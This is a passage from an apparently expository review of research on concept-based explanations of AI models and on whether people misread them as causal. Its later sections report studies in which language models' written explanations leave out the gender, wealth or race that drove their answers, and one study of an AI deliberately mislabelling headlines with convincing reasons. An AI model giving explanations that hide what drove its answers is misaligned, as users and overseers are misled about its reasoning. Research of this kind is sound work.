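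Abid and colleagues then removed the planted concept from the list. The method still returned five concepts, some of them helpful. For dogs on beds, they were "sofa", "dog", "bedclothes", "muzzle" and "headboard", from which a user might guess the bed. For dogs in snow, they were "mountain", "car", "dog", "minibike" and "headlight", and few people would infer snow from those.

When Abid and colleagues applied the method to a model that classifies skin conditions, the method sometimes returned "water" or "ashcan". They think these vectors resemble skin textures that the concept list had no name for, and that a practitioner can easily discard them. That's probably true of "ashcan", but the user has to know which suggestions are absurd, and "water" was the correct answer for one of the bird models. Even after discarding "ashcan", the user doesn't know which texture misled the model.

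The method's medical successes relied on concepts that the researchers had added for the purpose. One was "dark skin type". The training data for allergic contact dermatitis contained 259 pictures of the lightest skin and only 24 of dark skin, and the method identified dark skin as the cause of 23 of the model's 24 mistakes on dark-skinned patients with this condition. Another was "lateral view", for X-rays taken from the side. The method ranked it first for all 150 mistakes the researchers examined, but they had chosen only side views, knowing that the training data contained none. These results usefully confirm suspicions that the researchers already had.

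Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test in *Towards Procedural Fairness*, using TCAV to study how a classifier of toxic comments responds to sentiment. They built the concepts from short sentences such as "They are wonderful", so that nothing else could vary with the sentiment. With "they" as the subject, negative words raised the toxicity score and positive words did not. When the subject was gay people, Black people or Muslims, even very positive words raised it. When the subject was disabled people, very negative words did not raise it. The classifier's developers had already trained it to treat identity groups more equally, so the test found a bias that this training had not removed. But it could find such bias only for the groups the researchers had listed.

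Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, tested whether three classifiers of abusive language treat negative emotion as enough to make a sentence abusive. For example, "Stop calling them disgusting" contains a negative word but isn't abuse. The classifiers are named after their training data (Civil Comments, Jigsaw and TweetEval). The ordinary TCAV score, which ignores the size of the effect, was 1.0 for both Jigsaw and TweetEval, so the researchers also measured the size. For negative descriptions of protected groups, it was 0.15 for TweetEval and 0.04 for Jigsaw, and only TweetEval's was well above the level for random text.

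They checked this against 140 hateful and 140 harmless sentences that all contained such descriptions. From these they calculated a false-sufficiency score, which is 0.5 if a classifier can't tell the two kinds apart. TweetEval scored 0.50, Civil Comments 0.41 and Jigsaw 0.40, so TweetEval was the worst by both approaches.

The agreement was weaker for individual emotions. For anger, the Civil Comments and TweetEval classifiers had almost the same false-sufficiency scores (0.35 and 0.36), but their TCAV sizes were 0.02 and 0.17. Someone who relied on TCAV would have missed most of the problem with Civil Comments. Nejadgholi and colleagues suspect that this classifier doesn't encode negative emotion as a single coherent feature, in which case a single vector can't capture it. They warn that their scores are useful only for comparing classifiers, and that a good result doesn't mean a classifier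 has no flaws.

### Finding concepts automatically

An algorithm could write the list of concepts. Adebayo and colleagues briefly tested an early method, ACE, which cuts pictures into segments and uses groups of similar segments as concepts. The segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only 25 per cent of the examples. It was ineffective for the stripes and for the blurred background, which has no outline to cut around.

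More recent methods look for recurring patterns in the model's activations. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, add a way to decide which patterns are suspicious. They tested it on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land. For the class "waterbird", the method works as follows:

1. Cut patches from the pictures that the model calls waterbirds, and break their activations down into ten patterns.
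2. Collect the waterbirds that the model missed and the landbirds that it mistook for waterbirds.
3. Change the activations for each mistake slightly in the direction that would correct it, and record which patterns appear or disappear.

A waterbird that the model misclassifies still has a waterbird's body, so if correcting the mistake adds sea, the model was probably relying on sea. If correcting landbirds mistaken for waterbirds also removes sea, this becomes more likely. The score for each pattern is the average of these two effects. Patterns that scored above 0.55 were, on average, more than 80 per cent background, although the method was given no information about backgrounds.

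The method did less well on CelebA, the set of celebrity portraits, where the planted correlation was between blond hair and gender. None of the patterns matched gender closely. The suspicious ones seemed to show the shape and length of hair, which are partial clues to gender. Vitry and colleagues explain that gender is spread across the whole face, so no single patch captures it. ACE had much the same weakness with blur. The method also needs correct class labels and enough mistakes to analyse. If the available pictures all shared the model's bias, the model would make almost no mistakes on them, and the method would have little to analyse.

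*S$^2$COPE* (2026) describes concepts in words. On a set of skin pictures in which coloured stickers often appear next to harmless lesions, it produced "orange circular marker", "green circular patch" and "round sticker-like texture", without receiving the names of any artefacts. This is an improvement on "ashcan", because a dermatologist would recognise the problem at once. However, the method didn't pick out the artefact from the other concepts it listed. The researchers chose which concepts to act on using labels that showed which pictures had stickers.

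*BlueGlass* (2025) also relies on a person to look at a unit and find it odd. It applies a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many units of which only a few are active at once, to a model that finds objects in photographs. The researchers looked at the 64 examples that most activated each unit and named the units manually. One unit responded strongly to hands and appeared to encode a spurious correlation. Nobody had planted this correlation, so the case is closer to the engineer's situation than most of the other examples.

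Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to automate this judgement too, and describe their work as the first that aims to uncover spurious correlations without domain knowledge. They extract concepts from image models, calculate from the learned weights how strongly each concept feeds into others, and compare this strength with how often the concepts are active together. The strongest links affect the models' accuracy. When they neutralised the ten most important concepts for a class, the accuracy of CLIP, a model that links images and text, fell from 60 to 22 per cent, while neutralising random concepts did no harm. But this result doesn't show that the links flagged as spurious are spurious. The comparison also depends on the pictures used to count how often concepts occur together. If nearly all the zebras in those pictures stand on savannah, a strong link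 between zebras and savannah will look normal.

Automatic methods can also learn the wrong concepts. Sinha and Zhang report that when a model learned its own concepts from dashboard-camera footage, background features dominated and the concepts left out red lights. A person reading the list of concepts could learn that the model relies on the background, but would have to notice on their own that traffic lights were missing.

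Even a complete list of correlations would leave a decision to make. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for artefacts in text data, defines one as an attribute A that changes the probability of a label:

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y).

By this formula alone, stripes would count as an artefact for zebras, just as savannah does, and real praise would count as one in positive reviews. *UNMASK* also separates finding an artefact in the data from showing that the model relies on it, since a model may not use many of the correlations it could.

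These methods therefore depend less on a list written in advance. A user no longer has to think of stickers before looking for them, but the method still has to be able to represent the artefact, and someone has to recognise it as a problem. Most of the tests also used datasets whose biases the researchers already knew, which makes a discovery easier to recognise. A stricter test would repeat Adebayo and colleagues' user study with automatically discovered concepts, and ask people who know nothing about the artefact what is wrong with the model.

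## Do explanations lead people to false beliefs about causes?

A reader can draw two conclusions from "severe, because of swelling": that the model uses swelling, and that swelling causes arthritis. The explanation supports only the first, as Koh and colleagues warned, because a model can use anything correlated with the outcome. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* lists four sources of such a correlation. With invented examples about salaries, they are:

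- Direct causation: a degree gets someone a better-paid job.
- Reverse causation: a high salary pays for a penthouse.
- Confounding: people in big cities earn more and also take the train more often.
- Selection bias: a bank lends only to people with high salaries or rich parents. Among its customers, those without rich parents therefore earn more.

All four help a model predict salaries, but only direct causation is a reason to recommend something to someone who wants to earn more.

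*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) identifies conditions under which any feature that changes a model's output is a direct cause of the real outcome, or an activator or proxy of one. Even under those conditions, changing a proxy may not change the outcome. The causal conclusion is also risky if the data omit a direct cause, and few datasets about salaries or knees include every direct cause.

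### Degrees and office plants

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, tested whether people distinguish between the two conclusions. In their first experiment, 93 people imagined advising a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors: education, public or private sector, hours of sleep, a smart watch, an office plant, expensive haircuts, expensive clothes, frequent skiing and a rented penthouse.

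One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also saw a counterfactual explanation for each factor, stating what would have changed the prediction. For example, if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000.

For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they expected people with it to earn more. They also rated whether they would recommend it to Tom to raise his salary. The researchers used this second rating to measure causal belief. A second experiment repeated the comparison with larger groups and gave much the same results.

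| Comparison | Expected link with salary | Willingness to recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction against no AI, first experiment | Higher | No clear difference |
| Prediction against no AI, second experiment | Higher | Higher |
| Explanation against prediction, both experiments | No clear difference | Higher |

So the explanation made people more willing to recommend a factor without detectably changing how well they thought it predicted salary. The effect was small. Tešić and Hahn report η² = 0.03 for the first experiment, so a person's group accounted for roughly 3 per cent of the variation in the ratings. They found no clear effect for degrees and sector, perhaps because people already recommended these strongly and the ratings had little room to rise. The explanations did raise the ratings for things like smart watches and office plants, which people hardly associated with salary.

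Part of this shift may have been reasonable. The explanation group learned that an office plant alone would have changed the prediction, while the prediction group didn't know how much any factor mattered. A correlation that strong is some evidence of a cause. But people who reasoned this way should also have expected plant owners to earn more, and neither experiment detected a change in that expectation.

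The second experiment, with 271 people, also tested a remedy. Half the participants read a note that correlation does not imply causation. For those who saw explanations, the note also said that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations describe these correlations, not what causes a higher salary. The note appeared at the start and again before the questions.

After seeing the note, the explanation group was no longer clearly more willing to recommend the factors than the groups who saw only a prediction (p = 0.63). In Tešić and Hahn's pairwise comparisons, however, it was still more willing than the groups who heard nothing about AI (p ≤ 0.002). The note therefore seems to have removed what the explanation added, but not the effect of hearing that an AI system used the factors. With about 45 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest remaining effect of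 the explanation. People who saw the note repeatedly may also have guessed which answer the researchers wanted.

### Beliefs that outlast the explanation

Tom's AI system was fictional, and nobody lost anything by giving him bad advice. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) used real models and paid people according to how well they decided. In the first study, 607 laypeople chose whether to invest with borrowers described by ten traits, such as patience and competitiveness. Some saw a model's prediction of whether each borrower would repay. Others also saw how much each trait had contributed to the prediction. Everyone then made another round of decisions without help.

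Predictions alone had no clear lasting effect on how people weighed the traits. Explanations increased the weight people gave to competitiveness by 149 per cent and to patience by 59 per cent, even after people could no longer see them. The explanations had emphasised both traits, and people had already judged these traits in the same direction as the explanations did. People had initially relied most on agreeableness, which the explanations showed to be almost irrelevant. They gave it less weight while the explanations were visible, but afterwards went back to relying on it. In the final round, people who had seen explanations made the more profitable choice 56.5 per cent of the time, compared with 62.7 per cent for people who had seen only predictions.

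The second study involved 153 property experts, who estimated how much a flat's location, its balcony and the local share of Green voters each added to its price per square metre. Those who saw explanations later changed these estimates by an average of €299, compared with about €165 for those who saw only predictions and €166 for those who had no help. The estimates of those who saw explanations also moved closer to the explanation when the two agreed on whether a feature raised or lowered the price.

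This seems to conflict with Tešić and Hahn's finding that explanations did not change how predictive people thought a factor was. One likely reason is that the property experts saw an amount in euros for each feature, while Tom's adviser learned only that the prediction would change. Bauer and colleagues also didn't ask about causes. An expert who gives more weight to Green voters may have learned which districts are expensive, without thinking that these voters raise prices. But Bauer and colleagues' study shows that people, including experts, treat an explanation of a model as information about the world.

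### What carries over to concepts

The factors in Tešić and Hahn's study were inputs to the system, and Tom could have changed one by buying an office plant. Many concepts, such as a zebra's stripes, are not things people would try to change. The study's result is most likely to carry over to concepts that people might try to change, such as swelling, and to explanations with similar wording. An explanation based on a concept intervention can easily use such wording, for example "without the swelling, the model would have predicted a milder grade."

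Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large in unfamiliar fields, which for most patients would include medicine. They also suspect that explanations with several factors influence people less, and concept explanations often list many. The user studies of concept explanations below don't test these predictions, because they examine what people conclude about the model.

In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), people tried to infer a text model's output from its concepts. They were right 98 per cent of the time for beer reviews and 87 per cent for news stories with the study's own method, compared with 83 and 78 per cent with an older method. But an explanation can pass this test without showing how the model decided. For example, "charming, funny, warm" would pass for the hidden classifier that Zheng and colleagues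 describe.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), participants could change the concept values in bottleneck models. They made fewer changes as the study went on, which the researchers interpret as a sign that participants were learning how the model behaved. The researchers also warn that users have to think of probing the model themselves.

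*When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) tested whether people object when a model uses irrelevant information. The 59 participants saw pictures of trespassers near railway tracks, each with a simulated AI's judgement of whether the situation was dangerous. Five more pictures explained the judgement by showing what the AI treated as similar. If all five had the same background as the original, the AI had presumably used the background. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job.

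| Feature | Same in all five pictures | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Person's action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People should have preferred varied backgrounds, since a model that needs a particular background may fail elsewhere. But only 5 of the 59 clearly did, while 14 preferred the same background and 40 had no clear preference. When the distance varied, people on average rated the AI higher if the background stayed the same, even though the background was irrelevant and distance was the most relevant feature.

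We can't tell from the ratings whether people missed the repeated background or noticed it and didn't mind. Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have answered an easier question, whether the pictures showed what matters for danger, and ignored the background because it is irrelevant to danger. In either case, the explanation contained evidence of a spurious correlation, and most people did not act on it.

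### Highlighted words and written reasoning

Readers can also misjudge a model when the explanation directly shows how important each word was. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) coloured the words of short reviews to indicate importance and asked 50 people how important a particular word had been to the model. They assigned the colours at random so they could separate the effect of colour from everything else. Word length, capital letters and the strength of a word's sentiment all affected the answers. For example, short words seemed less important. Showing importance as bars instead of coloured backgrounds removed the effect of length, probably because long words no longer had a larger coloured area.

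*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found the effects of length and capital letters again, this time on Wikipedia texts. It used importance scores from a standard explanation method instead of random colours, which might have encouraged people to rely on their own judgement.

Language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and many people read this text as an account of how the model reached its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences influenced later ones. They took two models' solutions to simple arithmetic problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. They counted the deleted sentence as an influence if the later sentence changed in meaning. They then asked 80 people which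 of four sentences had influenced a later one. The participants were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing, and nobody got more than half right.

In one solution, the model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters". Deleting an earlier sentence that gave this distance made no difference. The sentence that influenced it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The distance was also in the original question, so the model could recover it without the deleted sentence. A reader who chose the sentence with the distance was wrong about the effect of deleting it, but right that the model needed the information. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can't predict the effects of small edits than that they misunderstand the whole solution. Accuracy was 38 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 21 per cent for Qwen-3, so the result may not hold for newer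 models.

Explanations by language models can also change what people believe about the world. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an AI system deliberately labelled false headlines as true and true ones as false. The labels alone misled people, and adding explanations increased the effect by a little under half for both true and false headlines. The study measured belief in headlines rather than causes, but it suggests that false claims are more persuasive when they come with reasons.

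### Do warnings help?

Tešić and Hahn's note about salaries had a clear effect, but warnings do not always work. Most of Müller and Klausing's participants didn't object to the repeated backgrounds, even though they had watched a video explaining that if the pictures are too similar, the AI may not be able to handle new ones. The salary note may have worked better because it addressed the exact mistake and appeared just before the questions.

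*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) tested more specific warnings with 316 people and a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Some people saw how much each input had contributed to an applicant's score. Others saw curves that showed how the score would change if one input changed. People often confuse these two kinds of explanation. In earlier interviews, one participant saw that three inputs had lowered the score and concluded that they should rise, although the explanation didn't show what raising them would do.

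Two groups could ask a chatbot questions while they studied the explanations. One version told people when they couldn't answer their question from the explanation, and why. The other version also gave them an explanation they could answer it from. Everyone then took a ten-question test without the chatbot, including six questions that people couldn't answer from the explanation. The table gives the share of these six for which people correctly chose "cannot tell from this explanation".

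| Help before the test | Contributions | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot states the limits and adds a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who had used the full chatbot also did better on the questions that had an answer, so they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" every time. They spent about six minutes longer on the study than people without a chatbot. The extra time may explain some of the improvement, but it can't easily explain the difference between the two chatbot groups, which took almost the same time.

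Extra explanations without a warning seem to help less. In the interviews, nine people saw several kinds of explanation side by side and mostly kept their mistaken readings. Some took apparent agreement between two explanations as confirmation.

Xuan and colleagues' questions were about the model, so the chatbot could always find the answers by running another analysis of it. But analyzing the model wouldn't show a patient whether reducing the swelling would slow the arthritis. The patient could be warned that the explanation doesn't answer this question, but the answer would have to come from medical evidence, such as a trial of a treatment that reduces swelling.

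## How can one test which concepts a model uses?

To test whether a model uses a concept such as swelling, a researcher can change that concept in the input, keep everything else the same, and measure how much the output changes. Adebayo and colleagues did this when they added hospital tags to clean X-rays. Most concepts are harder to change than a tag. A researcher can't add swelling to an image of a knee without altering other parts of the image, and the tone of an article depends on many words.

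### Effect and correlation

Without such an experiment, people can only compare inputs that happen to contain the concept with inputs that don't. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can go wrong with a classifier that labels news articles as positive or negative. Commentators often write harshly about politicians they oppose, so the choice of adjectives varies with the politician. If the classifier labels most articles about one politician negative, it may be politically biased, or it may only be responding to harsh adjectives.

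Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 articles about politician A contain harsh adjectives, compared with 20 of 100 about politician B. The classifier ignores names. Its score for "negative" is 0.9 if the adjectives are harsh and 0.1 if they are mild. The average score for articles about A is then

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74,

and the average for B is 0.26.

| Concept | Difference between articles as written | Change after an edit |
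|---|---|---|
| Politician (A instead of B) | 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48 | 0 |
| Adjectives (harsh instead of mild) | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | 0.80 |

The comparison suggests a strong political bias, but replacing B with A while keeping the adjectives changes nothing.

The causal effect of changing a concept C from c to c′ is

E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)],

where f(X) is the model's output for input X and E is the average over inputs. The term do(C = c′) means that someone sets the concept to c′, whatever it was before. Comparing the articles as written gives E[f(X) | C = c′] − E[f(X) | C = c] instead. The two can differ whenever something else that affects the output varies with the concept.

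Researchers can also measure a concept's effect on a single input by subtracting the model's output for the original from its output for the edited version. This can reveal effects that cancel out when averaged over many inputs. For example, a hiring model that favours women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs might show no average effect of gender.

### Ways to change a concept

The most direct way is to have people edit the text. They can delete or replace adjectives fairly easily, but changing which politician an article is about is harder. Feder and colleagues note that even with the name deleted, a classifier could probably still identify the politician from the topics. Hand editing is also slow and expensive.

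A language model can write the edited version instead. In 2021, Feder and colleagues considered this too hard for most texts, but it has since become common. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, use it to create test texts with known causes:

1. They draw a graph of which concepts influence which, and write a formula for each concept that includes some random noise.
2. A language model writes a text from the resulting concept values, a template and an imagined author.
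3. They change one concept, recalculate the concepts that depend on it with the same noise, and have the language model write the text again with the same template and author.

In step 3, a change can spread to other concepts. If education affects work experience in the graph, changing an applicant's education may also change their experience. The model's output then changes by the total effect of education. Changing education while keeping experience the same measures only the direct effect of education. The difference matters when people compare results, because a model that doesn't use education directly could still use the experience it leads to.

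Toker and colleagues made three datasets of this kind, for detecting diseases, screening CVs and predicting workplace violence, and used them to test how well different methods explain five models. The best methods compared each text with similar texts in which the concept had another value, but even these could be much better. Some language models, such as GPT-4o, responded very little to demographic concepts in the tests, perhaps because their developers had trained them not to. These results come from artificial texts, so they may not hold for real CVs, which can give subtler hints.

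Feder and colleagues' own method, CausaLM, leaves the text alone and removes the concept from the model's internal representation of it. They give a copy of the language model BERT extra training that penalises it for representing the concept, such as adjectives. The same training rewards it for keeping related concepts, such as the politician. The estimated effect is the difference between the classifier's average predictions with the original representation and with the altered one:

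effect = | E[f(φ(X))] − E[f(φ′(X))] |, added up over the classes,

where φ is the original representation and φ′ the one without the concept. For example, if the average probabilities of three classes change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6.

Keeping the related concepts matters because training that removes adjectives could also remove information about the politician, and the estimate would then include the politician's effect. Feder and colleagues found that an earlier method without this protection tended to overestimate effects. But users can protect only the concepts they think of. The same limit applies to the backgrounds in example pictures for a concept vector.

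CausaLM also changes the representation before the classifier learns its task, so it compares two classifiers. The one trained without information about adjectives may have learned to rely more on other clues. The result is therefore less direct evidence about the original classifier than the result of editing the text would be.

### Concepts that change almost nothing

When an algorithm finds the concepts, researchers can switch each one off inside the model. Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023) did this in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* for several methods that extract concepts from a language model's activations. A small network rebuilds the activations from ten concepts, and the rest of the language model makes a prediction from the rebuilt activations. The researchers measured each concept's impact by setting its value to zero and averaging the size of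 the change in the output.

These are the results for BERT on film reviews. ConceptSHAP is an earlier method for finding concepts, and HI-Concept is Zhao and colleagues' own.

| Method | BERT's predictions recovered | Average impact of a concept | Change in recovery without one concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 96.7% | 0.002 | 0.02 points |
| ConceptSHAP | 95.8% | 0.050 | 0.06 points |
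| K-means clusters | 98.7% | 0.038 | 1.56 points |
| HI-Concept | 94.5% | 0.104 | 9.47 points |

ConceptSHAP's ten concepts together recover almost all of BERT's predictions, but switching off any one of them makes almost no difference on average. Zhao and colleagues think many such concepts are correlated with the prediction without causing it. Alternatively, several concepts may carry the same information, so the model can do without any one of them. Switching them off one at a time can't distinguish these explanations.

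HI-Concept adds a reward for concepts that change the output when switched off. In one example, BERT misclassified a world news story about a basketball match as sport. ConceptSHAP's top concept highlighted phrases such as "as expected" and "on thursday", while HI-Concept's highlighted "dream team" and "game", which are much more useful for finding the cause of the error.

HI-Concept had the highest average impact in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, but it had an advantage because only HI-Concept was trained to increase impact. That training also shaped the small network that rebuilds the activations, so the network may have learned to depend heavily on single concepts. A high impact shows that the model with rebuilt activations depends on the concept, but BERT itself may depend on it less.

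### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Kumar and Ahuja object to tests that switch concepts off. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, or may disturb other concepts. It can also create activations unlike any the model normally produces, the same problem Hase and colleagues described for masked text.

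Their alternative is to check whether someone could work out the model's output from the explanation, without changing the model. This requires a surrogate, a rule for predicting the output from the explanation. Kumar and Ahuja argue that earlier tests made explanations look faithful by using surrogates that were too complex. For example, ConceptSHAP's test trains an extra network with about a million parameters to rebuild the model's activations from the concepts. A user who sees only the concepts can't do that calculation. Earlier tests also ignored the importance scores that users see next to the concepts.

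Their own measure, SURF, uses a weighted sum:

estimated score for a class = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + …,

where s₁ is how strongly the first concept is present in the picture and a₁ is its importance for the class. One of SURF's error measures is half the sum of the differences between the model's class probabilities and the estimated ones. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for the worst possible one.

Kumar and Ahuja compared these tests on three explanations whose quality they knew. The first, a perfect explanation, used the weights of the model's own final layer. The second had random importances, and the third had random concepts as well. ICE, another method for finding concepts, has its own test. For the two older tests, the table shows how often the surrogate chose the same class as the model.

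| Explanation | ConceptSHAP's test | ICE's test | SURF error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0% | 100% | 0.00 |
| Random importances | 9.0% | 100% | 0.86 |
| Random concepts and importances | 97.6% | 3.3% | 0.88 |

ConceptSHAP's test scored a random explanation far above a perfect one, and ICE's test did not detect that an explanation's importances were random. Only SURF ranked all three explanations correctly.

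Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods that find concepts without labels. On a network that classifies photographs of objects, errors ranged from 0.20, for a sparse autoencoder, to 0.93. Predictions from the concepts found by ICE, another of the methods, matched the network's class 98.9 per cent of the time but had an error of 0.63, so they gave a very misleading picture of the probabilities the network assigned to the other classes. On a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, estimates from the sparse autoencoder's concepts were off by an average of 3.7 years, compared with 32.6 years for a method called CDISCO.

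Some of the methods calculate a concept's importance from how sensitive the output is to it, and these importances may not work as weights in a sum. A high SURF error could partly reflect this mismatch. Kumar and Ahuja defend the simple sum by arguing that people have to connect the explanation to the prediction somehow, and that an explanation that needs a complex surrogate still leaves them with a complex model to understand. This argument is convincing if users treat the importances as weights, and many probably do.

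A low SURF error doesn't show that the concepts have the right names. The perfect explanation in the table contains only the model's own weights and no concepts a person could recognise. SURF also works only at the last layer, where the model calculates its scores with a weighted sum.

### Hiding parts of the picture

*ConceptSMILE* tests an earlier step, from the picture to the concept. It divides a picture into a few regions, blacks some of them out, and measures how much each concept's score changes. After repeating this 50 times per picture, it trains a second model to predict the score changes based on which regions are hidden. This second model shows which regions each concept depends on.

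The study used 40 photographs of the retina, the back of the eye, and tested the concepts of lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. It compared concept scores from MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, with scores from a general model that answers questions about pictures. When more of the vessels were hidden, the general model's vessel score usually changed more, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.71 across four datasets. MedSAM's correlations for vessels were only 0.13 to 0.50, although it was better at locating vessels and optic discs in most of the tests.

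A model can predict how a concept score changes even when the score depends on the wrong part of the eye. For lesions in one dataset, the trained model explained 89 per cent of the variation in MedSAM's scores. But the regions it identified as important matched the real lesions with a ROC-AUC of only 0.18, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the scores apparently depended on something other than the lesions.

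*ConceptSMILE* also tests whether irrelevant marks change the explanation. After a hospital logo was added, the old and new explanations for MedSAM's vessels had an overlap of between 0.25 and 0.43, where 1 means no change. Clinicians should be wary of an explanation that a logo can change this much.

These tests measure changes in the concept scores, not in a diagnosis, so they can show that the "lesion" score depends on the wrong region but not whether a diagnostic model uses lesions. The researchers also warn that their results do not prove a causal link, and that black patches may not resemble any change that could occur in a real eye.

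### Checking a language model's own account

Language models can explain their answers in words, often by referring to concepts in the question. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) open *Walk the Talk?* with an example in which GPT-3.5 judges which of two people is better qualified to be a nurse. The model chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations mentioned skills, traits and age but never gender.

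To look for such omissions more generally, they use a second language model, GPT-4o, as an assistant:

1. The assistant lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages and genders.
2. It rewrites the question to remove one concept or swap its value between the two people.
3. The model under test answers the original and each new version 50 times.
4. The assistant reads the explanations and decides which concepts they present as reasons.

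The effect of a concept C on question x is

effect = average over the changes of D(P(answer | changed x), P(answer | x)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is 0 if the model gives each answer as often as before, and it grows as the answers change. Matton and colleagues compare each effect with the share of explanations that cite the concept. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the two across its concepts, so it is 1 if the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects. A statistical model combines information from similar questions, since 50 answers give only a rough estimate for each one.

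They used 30 questions from BBQ, a test for social bias, and 30 from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The brackets give the range that contains the true score with 90 per cent probability under the statistical model.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42–1.00) | 0.50 (0.18–0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24–0.86) | 0.34 (0.05–0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28–0.91) | 0.30 (0.01–0.59) |
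| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 (0.49–1.00) | – |

The less capable models scored higher, but the ranges overlap so much that this order could be due to chance. On five of the bias questions, the text made the right answer clear, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude all scored 0.95. The low scores came from questions without a clear answer, where a model can more easily rely on a stereotype and then give other reasons for its answer.

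One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to say who is "generally incompetent". These are GPT-4o's results:

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
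| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o almost always answered that it couldn't tell, and said this was because the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about the men's wealth, it often chose the man who asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues conclude that references to social groups trigger the caution that developers train into their models, and that the models' explanations hide this.

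The explanations also hid bias. In another question, a Black man fidgets with his pockets and a White woman asks about prices, and the model has to say who was trying to buy drugs. GPT-4o chose the person asking about prices 8 per cent of the time. That share more than doubled when the researchers swapped the roles, so that the Black man asked about prices. GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned race or gender. This strong effect seems to conflict with Toker and colleagues' tests, in which demographic concepts had only a weak effect on GPT-4o. The effect may be stronger here because the bias questions directly invite a stereotype.

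Explanations also left out influential concepts in medicine. In one case, a 19-year-old with anorexia collapses at cheerleading practice and arrives at hospital "alert and oriented". When the researchers removed this description of her mental state, Claude's preferred treatment changed from cognitive behavioural therapy to psychiatric care in hospital. Her mental state had the largest effect of any concept, but Claude's explanations never cited it. They always cited her blood pressure and pulse, which had much less effect. Claude may have been right to use her mental state, but a doctor who read the explanation would not know that the recommendation depended on it.

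Such omissions can occur even when the faithfulness score is good. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake-sale question, although wealth had an effect of 0.28 and only 2 per cent of its explanations cited wealth. The score can also be high when no concept mattered much. On a question about which of two office workers is productive, GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the workers were doing, and its faithfulness score was 0.80, but no concept had an effect above 0.03. The individual effects are therefore more informative than the overall score.

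All these models date from 2024 or earlier. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) tests newer models by editing the parts of a picture that a model cites in its explanation and asking the model again. Four models, including versions of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, had average faithfulness scores of only 0.44 to 0.51 out of 1. This method starts from the concepts a model cites, so it is less suited than Matton and colleagues' method to finding influential concepts that the explanation leaves out.

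*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests whether language models can edit a text so that their own prediction changes. The edits worked 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size. This need not contradict Matton and colleagues' ranking, because the task is different. A model can change its prediction by turning praise into criticism without revealing that a name or an accent also influenced the original prediction.

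### When one concept reveals another

All these tests can miss a concept that the model can infer from something else. Matton and colleagues give the example of deleting an applicant's race from a CV but leaving the name. A language model may infer the race from the name and give the same answer. The test would then show no effect of race, even if race strongly influenced the answer.

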